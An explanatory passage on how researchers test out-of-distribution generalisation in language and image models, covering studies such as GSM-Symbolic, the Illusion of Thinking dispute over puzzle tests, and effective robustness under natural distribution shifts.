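A model can do well on new questions of a familiar kind but still fail when a problem is longer, combines known steps in a new way or comes from a different source. Handling such problems is called out-of-distribution generalisation, and researchers have four main ways to test it. The table orders them by how much control they give the evaluator over the training data.

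| Design | Example | What a success shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model from scratch on known data | Train only on sums below 1,000, then test longer sums | The model generalised from those data and no others | The models are usually small and the tasks artificial |
| Withhold part of the fine-tuning data | Fine-tune a pretrained model on short sums, then test long ones | The model can do more than the fine-tuning data contained | Pretraining may have included the withheld part |
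| Alter a familiar problem | Ask for the sum in base nine | The model does not depend on the familiar version | The altered problem may be harder or ambiguous |
| Set a problem with no known answer | Ask for a proof that nobody has found | The model did not recall the solution | A few successes give no success rate |

The company with the addition model is using the second design, so its model may already have met six-digit sums in pretraining.

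### Small models trained on known data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) removed that doubt in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch on strings of letters. They were studying chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their problems used two basic operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem gave a sequence of operations, and the model had to write the string after every step.

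When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data, the models got every step and answer right in 100% of cases. When the models had trained on three of the four possible pairs and the test used the fourth, they succeeded in 0.01% of cases. If the test pair included an operation that was missing from the training data, they never succeeded.

Scoring the steps and the final answers separately showed that one could be right when the other was wrong. On the missing fourth pair, which moves the first letter to the end twice, the models' reasoning steps were always right but their final answers were almost always wrong. Another test took models that had learned to change the letters and then move one, and reversed the order. Their steps were always wrong, but their answers were always right. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model could follow the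 order it had learned and still reach the correct string. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have reported perfect generalisation on this second test.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the length and format of the problems. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with a certain number of steps did well on that number and failed on others. To vary the format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. Insertions did the most harm, and changes to the letters or the named operations mattered more than changes to the surrounding words.

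#### How far the result extends

The experiment shows convincingly that a model can master a few procedures without learning a general method for combining them, but it is weaker evidence about large commercial models. The training data contained only two operations and three pairs, so memorising three procedures worked just as well as learning to combine operations, and training did little to favour combining them. Training on more varied combinations might produce a different result. For example, the models that Park and colleagues trained on the Countdown number game succeeded with expressions of unfamiliar structure.

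Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights. They found similar trends when they fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on the same kind of artificial strings. This makes size a less likely explanation for the trends, but fine-tuning on one narrow task may itself make a model less flexible. The researchers acknowledge that artificial strings lack the richness of natural language, and that outsiders cannot measure how far a test question is from a commercial model's training data.

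Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on data in which the previously unseen operations made up about 0.015%, and the models quickly learned to handle them. The researchers take this as a sign of how much the models rely on having seen similar patterns. It could equally mean that the models already had most of what they needed to perform the operations.

Their theoretical argument is an upper limit on the error in the test:

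$$R_{\text{test}}(f)\le \hat R_{\text{train}}(f)+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the limit fails. $\Delta$ measures how different the training and test distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For a pair of operations that never occurred in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least $2B$. No loss can exceed $B$, so the limit is consistent with any result from perfect success to complete failure. For the company's test, $\Delta$ is 0.999999, because only one test question in a million is a sum of two numbers below 1,000. A program that had learned to carry digits would still make no errors. A large difference between distributions is therefore a reason to test a model, but does not show that it will fail.

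### Withholding part of the data

Few researchers can afford to train a capable language model from scratch, so most start with a pretrained one and control only the later training. They withhold combinations, lengths, difficulty levels or whole domains from that training data. Hupkes and colleagues describe tests of this kind in which translation models trained on standard text had to translate noisy internet posts, and language models had to handle text from other periods.

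A model that fails on longer problems than it was trained on may not know the method, or may know it but be unable to carry it out for so many steps. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, on small problems and tested it on larger ones. With a tool that could search its input, Mamba solved problems about networks of up to 1,000 points. It extrapolated less well on the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle in which each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, so a failure there could have either cause.

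#### One shifted test set is not enough

Researchers often test out-of-distribution generalisation on a single dataset and assume that the result holds for others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They fine-tuned models from the open OPT and OLMo2 families on up to 128 examples from either the SNLI or the MNLI dataset, then tested each model on seven datasets it had not been trained on.

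After fine-tuning on SNLI, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 96.1% on new SNLI examples, 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS. Guessing would score 50% on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but may differ in meaning. An evaluator who used only MNLI would have concluded that the model generalised well, but would have concluded from PAWS alone that it had learned nothing useful. The largest OLMo2 model scored slightly lower on MNLI (84.1%) but much higher on PAWS (69.6%).

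Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether gains on one shifted dataset go along with gains on another. They measured each model repeatedly during fine-tuning. A plain correlation between two datasets would be misleading, because a model that is getting better at the task will usually improve on both. They therefore fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts accuracy on dataset $d$ from in-domain accuracy (accuracy on new examples from the fine-tuning dataset), and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted values:

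$$e_t^d=s_t^d-f^d(s_t^{\text{ind}}),\qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2}=\operatorname{corr}(e^{d_1},e^{d_2})$$

Here $s_t^d$ is accuracy on dataset $d$ at point $t$ in fine-tuning, and $s_t^{\text{ind}}$ is in-domain accuracy at the same point. The quantity $\rho$ is a partial correlation. An invented example with two shifted datasets, A and B, shows how much a partial correlation can differ from a plain correlation.

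| Point in fine-tuning | In-domain accuracy | A | B | A minus prediction | B minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 43% | +2 | −2 |
| 2 | 70% | 58% | 57% | −2 | +2 |
| 3 | 80% | 68% | 67% | −2 | +2 |
| 4 | 90% | 82% | 73% | +2 | −2 |

The best straight-line fits predict accuracy 10 points below in-domain accuracy on A and 15 points below on B. After controlling for in-domain accuracy, the correlation between A and B is −1, so whenever the model does better than predicted on A, it does worse than predicted on B. The plain correlation is 0.94, which could wrongly suggest that either dataset can stand in for the other.

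Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the real data. The same two datasets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither model size nor the choice of fine-tuning dataset explained the differences. The study covers only one task and models of up to about 32 billion weights, and its checks for contamination were mostly inconclusive. When a model scores close to 50% throughout, as OPT did on PAWS, the differences between its actual and predicted scores are probably mostly noise, so the correlations for those datasets are not very informative. The gap between 86.0% and 49.7% doesn't depend on the correlations, though, and is reason enough to use several shifted datasets.

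#### Looking inside the model

Even several datasets cover only a few of the possible shifts. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a model's internal computations whether it would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two amounts. The researchers located the parts of the network that carry the comparisons with the lower and upper amounts. They then changed an irrelevant detail, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and checked whether the model still made the same comparisons internally.

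To do this, they copied the relevant internal values from the new question into the model while it processed questions it was known to answer correctly. If the output changed to match the new question, the model was probably still using its usual method. Across five tasks, their best method was on average 13.84% better than earlier ones at ranking right answers above wrong ones. It requires access to the model's internals and some knowledge of how the model solves the task, and researchers have only part of that knowledge for open-ended tasks. It can supplement tests of behaviour but cannot yet replace them.

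### Altering familiar problems

Evaluators can test generalisation without knowing a model's training data by changing a problem that the model has probably seen often. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of eleven kinds of task. For example, they tested addition in base nine, where the digits stop at 8 and 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. GPT-4 and other models of the time usually did better than chance under the altered rules but consistently worse than under the familiar ones.

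The drop suggests that the models' original performance depended partly on familiarity. But they still did better than chance, which they would not have done if they had only memorised answers. People who add well in base ten also make more mistakes in base nine. The researchers therefore included simpler questions to check whether a model had understood the new rule, which helps to distinguish misunderstanding the rule from failing to apply it.

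#### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The researchers suggested, as one possible explanation, that the original problems may have been in the models' training data. They also hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

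They also pointed to the variation in scores between the 50 sets of 100 problems. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 points for one model and around 15 for another. Chance alone can produce gaps of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points above the worst. The models did solve some problems with one set of numbers and not with another, but their scores varied no more than expected from a model with a constant error rate.

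Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a mixed-effects model like the one NIST recommends, which allows some templates to be harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change between the original problems and the new versions, but that is still more than the one false positive expected from 20 tests at the 5% level.

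They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, a difference Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged unimportant. To measure its effect, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. A problem containing 44 and 58 gets 3.4, and one containing 440 and 580 gets 5.4. After they allowed for number size, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8 models.

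A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model's accuracy stayed the same. With only 100 original problems, a test can easily miss a real drop of a few points. Nor is it conclusive that 21 of 25 models did worse, because all of them were tested on the same 100 originals. If those problems happened to have easier numbers, accuracy would drop for nearly every model, with or without contamination.

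Długosz and colleagues looked for separate explanations for the models whose performance did change. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write code to do the arithmetic, which suggests it had trouble with calculation. The smallest Gemma model did about as well on both sets when the prompt made it list the known quantities first. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, they could find no explanation except learned patterns. All the models had fewer than 30 billion weights, and none was recent.

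#### Irrelevant details

Accuracy fell most when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant detail to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On such problems, one small model's accuracy fell by more than 65 percentage points, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

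The analysis *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the altered problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Accuracy again fell sharply on these. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added detail was truly irrelevant and kept only 117 of 945. One rejected detail was that the same bags "used to contain 8 kgs each" last season, which a reader might take as relevant. On the remaining problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

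Ambiguous wording therefore probably explains much of the original drop, at least for strong models. However, GPT-5.5 is a language model, so it may have removed details that mislead language models but not people. A second model that did the same check agreed with GPT-5.5 only modestly and kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, but the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. With 117 problems, the test cannot rule out a loss of a few points, but it does rule out a loss close to the original 32 points for problems of this kind.

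### A dispute over puzzles

Puzzles let evaluators raise the difficulty step by step under fixed rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave four puzzles to models that write a long chain of thought before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

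Most of the argument was about two of the puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

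#### Impossible puzzles and long answers

Apple researchers tested models on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds only three people, and counted every failure against the models. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that these puzzles have no solution. Lawsen also objected to the Tower of Hanoi test, which required the model to list every move. At about 10 tokens per move, a list for 13 disks would need around 82,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000.

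When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because the program appears in many textbooks and a model could recall it.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response. They removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their main conclusion. Models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, where the shortest solution takes at most 255 moves and fits easily within the limit. Lawsen had conceded that the failures came too early for the limit to be the direct cause, and suggested that the models stopped early because they predicted a long answer. This would explain unfinished lists of moves, but not the illegal moves that appeared early in many answers.

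#### Small errors over many moves

A model that has learned the method for solving a puzzle can still fail because of an occasional error, even if it gets each move right 99% of the time regardless of the puzzle's size.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Accuracy collapses between five and ten disks, though the model is no worse at choosing each move. Such slips could also explain why models did no better when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, since a model can know the method and still make mistakes in carrying it out. But slips at a constant rate cannot explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which suggests that its error rate was not constant. Accuracy also collapsed on much shorter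 puzzles, such as River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and a puzzle in which four red and four blue checkers swap places, which takes 24. With 99% accuracy per move, models would have solved these about 90% and 79% of the time.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer was not the whole cause. But splitting the solution into short parts does not reduce the number of moves it needs, so errors can still accumulate.

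In River Crossing, the same model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, two pairs can repeatedly cross and one can return, so a long solution needs only one simple idea. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is to work out.

Later researchers changed the test to separate these causes. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size, and stopped at eight disks, where Shojaee and colleagues had reported almost complete collapse. *LEAD* (2026) gave models the solution method and had them report the position after every move as well as the move itself, to distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the disks.

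#### Whether to allow tools

Shojaee and colleagues did not let models run code, because they wanted to test reasoning and not just the ability to get an answer. They compared this restriction to a mathematics teacher asking students to integrate by hand. The restriction is reasonable if the claim is about working without tools, but most people who need a long calculation would let the model run code.

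Letting a model run code can change the result of a generalisation test. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two Qwen3 models could run code while solving a problem with many successive steps. When the researchers disabled code execution after step 31, accuracy on the next step was between 0% and 0.4%, about the same as guessing, although the models could still see their earlier work. Extra attempts did not help. The models could solve long problems with code execution but not without it, and a single verdict on whether they "can reason" would hide that difference.

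Early-2025 models did fail to solve some of the original puzzles without tools, including some with short solutions, but these results do not establish a general limit on reasoning. Some of the puzzles were impossible, and the longest tested accuracy over hundreds of moves as well as the ability to find a method. The four types of puzzle are also a narrow sample of reasoning tasks, as Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge.

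### Problems with no known answer

A model cannot have memorised a solution that did not exist when it was trained. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. Both concern linear programming, which means finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, for example by choosing the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with limited materials.

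One solution is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Its number of arithmetic steps grows only moderately with the number of variables and constraints, and does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Gil Kalai (2026) discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...*. The constraints of a linear program define a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, and according to the conjecture, a fairly short path along the edges connects any two of its corners. The disproof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

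These results are much stronger evidence of generalisation than success on altered school problems. Recall of a stored solution cannot explain them, and the Lean check rules out the possibility that the disproof only looks convincing. They are also hard to reconcile with the broad reading of Zhao and colleagues' experiment, on which chain-of-thought reasoning fails under even moderate shifts. The proofs might recombine techniques from published papers, which would arguably make them close to the training data, and mathematicians may be able to say how much of each proof is new. But evaluators need to decide what counts as far from the training data before they see the results. If they can classify any success as close afterwards, the claim that models fail far from their data can never be tested.

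The proofs do not show how often such a model succeeds. Two solved problems could come from 10 attempts, a success rate of 20%, or from 10,000, a rate of 0.02%. Developers also have much more reason to publish successes than failures. The proofs show that AI can solve a major open problem, but a mathematician deciding whether to spend a month's computing budget on a particular conjecture also needs to know the success rate.

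To estimate a success rate, evaluators would have to fix a list of open problems in advance, give the model the same computing budget for each, and report every attempt and any human help. Failures would still be hard to interpret, because a model that fails to prove a conjecture may lack the ability, or the conjecture may be false. Asking for a proof of a false conjecture would repeat the mistake of setting an unsolvable task, as in River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three.

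## Testing robustness to naturally changed data

Most systems face smaller changes than an unproved theorem, such as a hospital buying a new scanner or a wildlife project moving its cameras to another forest. Researchers call these natural distribution shifts because nobody altered the data on purpose. The X-ray classifier lost 17 points under such a shift at the second hospital. An evaluator can use a tolerance to decide whether one system is robust. Comparing several systems is harder, since a system may do well on shifted data either because it is robust or because it performs well in general.

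### Separating robustness from accuracy

Accuracy on shifted data is not a fair measure of robustness by itself. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate this with two image classifiers. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on the shifted one, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. Model B is still more accurate on the shifted data, although it lost 14 points and model A lost only 5. The size of the drop is not a fair measure either, because it depends partly on the model's original accuracy.

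Their solution is to ask whether a model does better on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy predicts. They call the difference effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ is the prediction. To find $\beta$, the researchers ran 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet without any special attempt to make them robust, on both tests and fitted a line:

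$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x)=w\,\text{logit}(x)+b,\qquad \text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and the models lie much closer to a straight line on it than on the percentage scale.

Two models' scores on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the rebuilt version of the test, are enough to draw a rough line. The line through the scores of AlexNet and the best model Recht and colleagues tested has $w\approx0.91$ and $b\approx-0.48$. If models A and B had been tested on both, the results would be as follows.

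| Model | Ordinary test | Predicted on shifted test | Actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68.6% | 75% | +6.4 points |
| B | 90% | 82.0% | 76% | −6.0 points |

A high effective robustness is not always good news. Suppose a developer applies a new training method to model B and ends up with model A. Effective robustness rises by more than 12 points, but the model is now worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which compares a treated model $f'$ with the same model $f$ before treatment:

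$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f)$$

In the example it is 75 − 76 = −1 point. A useful method should make both measures positive.

Effective robustness and relative robustness did conflict in practice. Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand tiny alterations designed to fool it. On a test that scores a model by its worst answer among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But for ResNet50, a common design, their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, so models without the training were still the better choice.

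Neither measure replaces a tolerance. Model A has high effective robustness but would fail a requirement to lose no more than 4 points.

### Artificial damage as a stand-in for natural change

Collecting new photographs is expensive, so researchers often add noise, blur or simulated fog to existing ones. Taori and colleagues checked whether robustness to these edits predicts robustness to natural changes. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts.

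Robustness to artificial image damage predicted very little about robustness to natural shifts. Among the nonstandard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Both correlations use robustness averaged over many kinds of damage. Robustness to some single kinds, such as changes in brightness, was a better predictor, but none predicted natural shifts consistently, and training on such damage did not give models substantial robustness to new datasets.

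Larger and more varied training data helped most, though not by much. Models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points on the new datasets. Two models trained on the same 300 million images from Google scored 1.1 and −0.23 points. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Training on a random fraction of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, which suggests that variety matters more than quantity.

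One of the natural tests, ImageNet-A, behaved differently because it contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for stronger models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Evaluators who build a test from one model's mistakes should expect later models to improve on it very quickly, whether or not they are more robust.

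### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same straight-line pattern on datasets other than ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy exactly. The $R^2$ was 0.997 for a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For photographs from new wildlife cameras, it was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet and only 0.536 for the others.

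Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images usually changed its ordinary and shifted accuracy together, keeping the model close to the line that relates the two. Where such a line holds, a buyer can choose between models by their ordinary accuracy, and a developer who raises ordinary accuracy can expect shifted accuracy to rise too.

The exception most relevant to the X-ray buyer was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals that models must sort into tumour and no tumour. Models that scored 95% at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% at a new one, so a high score at familiar hospitals was almost useless for predicting performance at a new one. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced this spread but did not remove it.

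#### What made CLIP more robust

The first models to score far above the ImageNet line came from CLIP, a method OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learns from images and their captions on the web, and the original version used 400 million pairs. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points on ImageNetV2, but CLIP models lost about 6. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 is therefore about 6 points above the rough line.

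CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, where they came from, the use of captions in training, the use of written prompts in testing, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. The model trained with captions stayed close to the line for ordinary ImageNet models.

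Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they turned the captions of 15 million web images into class labels by simple word matching and trained an image classifier without any language model. The classifier performed as well as CLIP trained on the same images. They conclude that the varied training images produced nearly all the robustness, and that captions helped only by making such a varied collection easier to use.

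The measurements in these studies are now mainly of historical interest because they cover image classifiers from 2022 and earlier. The method also requires an ordinary test that matches the training data, which outsiders can rarely build for a commercial model.

### When training data differ or are unknown

Even when the training data is known, the choice of ordinary test can reverse which models look more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when the ordinary test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was drawn from YFCC.

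A model usually scores lower on an ordinary test that doesn't match its training data. The line then predicts a low score on the shifted test too, and the model beats the prediction easily. Shi and colleagues propose to use one ordinary test for each source of training data:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b$$

where $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two tests. On one variant of CIFAR-10, the average effective robustness of ImageNet models fell from 3.91 points to 0.56 under this method. CLIP's advantage shrank as well.

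CLIP's smaller losses in accuracy still benefit a user who needs a model to work on both ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same objects. But they are weak evidence that CLIP is more robust in general, because a shift away from ImageNet is not a shift away from CLIP's own training data.

Researchers who lack a model's training data can look inside the model for signs of robustness. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) found that many robust CLIP models have a few internal values far larger than the rest, while none of the non-robust models they compared did. An evaluator could treat such values as a hint of robustness, but some robust models lack them, and the study covers only shifts from ImageNet.

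#### The same pattern in language models

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar pattern in language models. For more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training), they compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to test questions from benchmarks including MMLU and HellaSwag. The two losses followed a smooth curve when plotted against each other. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, while changing the model's size or architecture had little effect.

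An evaluator who fits a baseline to open models and applies it to a commercial one may therefore be using the wrong curve. Most of the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were small, with around 420 million weights, so the result may not extend to the largest systems. A predictable loss also does not guarantee useful accuracy. One of their models never did better than guessing on a set of hard science questions, although its loss on them followed the curve.

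#### Measuring shift by human difficulty

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, avoid the question of training data altogether. They define the degree of shift by how much harder an image has become for people:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_{ud}$ are people's average accuracies, on the logit scale, for distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for undistorted ones. If people average 95% on undistorted images and 73% on blurred ones, the logits are about 3 and 1. If $s_{ud}$ is 0.5, the shift is (1 − 3)/0.5 = −4.

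The researchers applied this to 65 distortion conditions and sorted them into four levels, from nearly undistorted to unrecognisable. At the last level people were only guessing, so little can be learned from a model's failure there. They then compared which mistakes people and models made. Models that combine vision and language made the most consistently human-like mistakes. The ranking of two other designs, convolutional networks and vision transformers, reversed between moderate and strong distortion, which an average over all the distortions would have hidden.

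The scale allows a fair comparison between distortions such as blur and low contrast, and anyone can use it on a closed model. Evaluators still need to know the training data, however, because a scan from an unfamiliar machine may look just as clear to a radiologist and yet be far from anything the model has seen. The study also tested only artificial distortions of everyday objects, with four people per condition, and performance on such distortions is a poor predictor of performance under natural shifts.

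### Where the line misleads

A spurious correlation is a link that helps in training but does not hold elsewhere, such as the metal marker on the films of the sickest patients. A model that relies on one should gain accuracy on the ordinary test and lose it on the shifted one. If models that do better on the ordinary test also do better on the shifted one, that does not by itself show that spurious correlations are rarely a problem.

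Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the tests are flawed. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article on their work, gives the example of a classifier that takes any animal on green grass for a cow. New photographs will reveal this shortcut only if they show cows elsewhere or other animals on grass. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on such shortcuts, and prove that under those conditions there should not be a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data. Most of the leading tests they audited do show this correlation, so success on them is poor evidence that a model has avoided shortcuts. They recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic,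 that break the usual correlations in the data.

#### Failures inside a good average

A positive line can also coexist with failures on most of the data. Suppose a hospital replaces an older classifier with a newer one that does better on the ordinary test, and both are applied to the following patients.

| Patients at the second hospital | Older classifier | Newer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (75% of patients) | 78% | 76% |
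| Group 2 (25% of patients) | 40% | 70% |
| All patients | 68.5% | 74.5% |

The newer classifier is 6 points better on average but worse for three quarters of the patients.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing benchmarks for groups of shifted examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to have lower shifted accuracy. Their program looks for the subset with the strongest negative correlation. For chest X-rays, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy across 1,800 models was 0.86 on all the shifted images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. The subset contained more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. Such a subset made up about half of a set of online comments, but only 6% of a set of drawings.

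A program that searches for a pattern may find one by chance, so the researchers chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so the chosen subsets are not simply collections of hard or mislabelled images. The result is established only for these images, because the study did not test whether the same kinds of patient show the pattern elsewhere.

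A correlation also doesn't show how large the harm is. In the invented table, the newer classifier is only 2 points worse for the larger group. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an account from MIT LIDS, reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. A hospital would need the models' accuracies on those patients to tell whether the disadvantage is slight or dangerous.

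#### Noise, collapsed models and missing labels

Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relationship between accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colours were a misleading clue to their labels. With few wrong labels, ordinary and shifted accuracy rose together, but with many, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. In an experiment with satellite images, the reversal disappeared when the researchers stopped training before the model had fitted all the wrong labels. Fitting noisy training data perfectly can therefore reduce accuracy on shifted data even when it doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy.

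Models that give the same answer for everyone can make accuracy on two datasets appear linearly related when it isn't. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of models to predict whether people in the United States earn more than $50,000 a year, and many of the models gave the same answer for everyone. If 60% of people in one state and 70% in another earn less than that, every model that always answers "less" scores exactly 60% in the first state and 70% in the second, so all of these models fall on the same point in a plot of one accuracy against the other. A large cluster at that point, with some working models elsewhere, can produce a high $R^2$. Plotting the models before trusting the fit would reveal the cluster.

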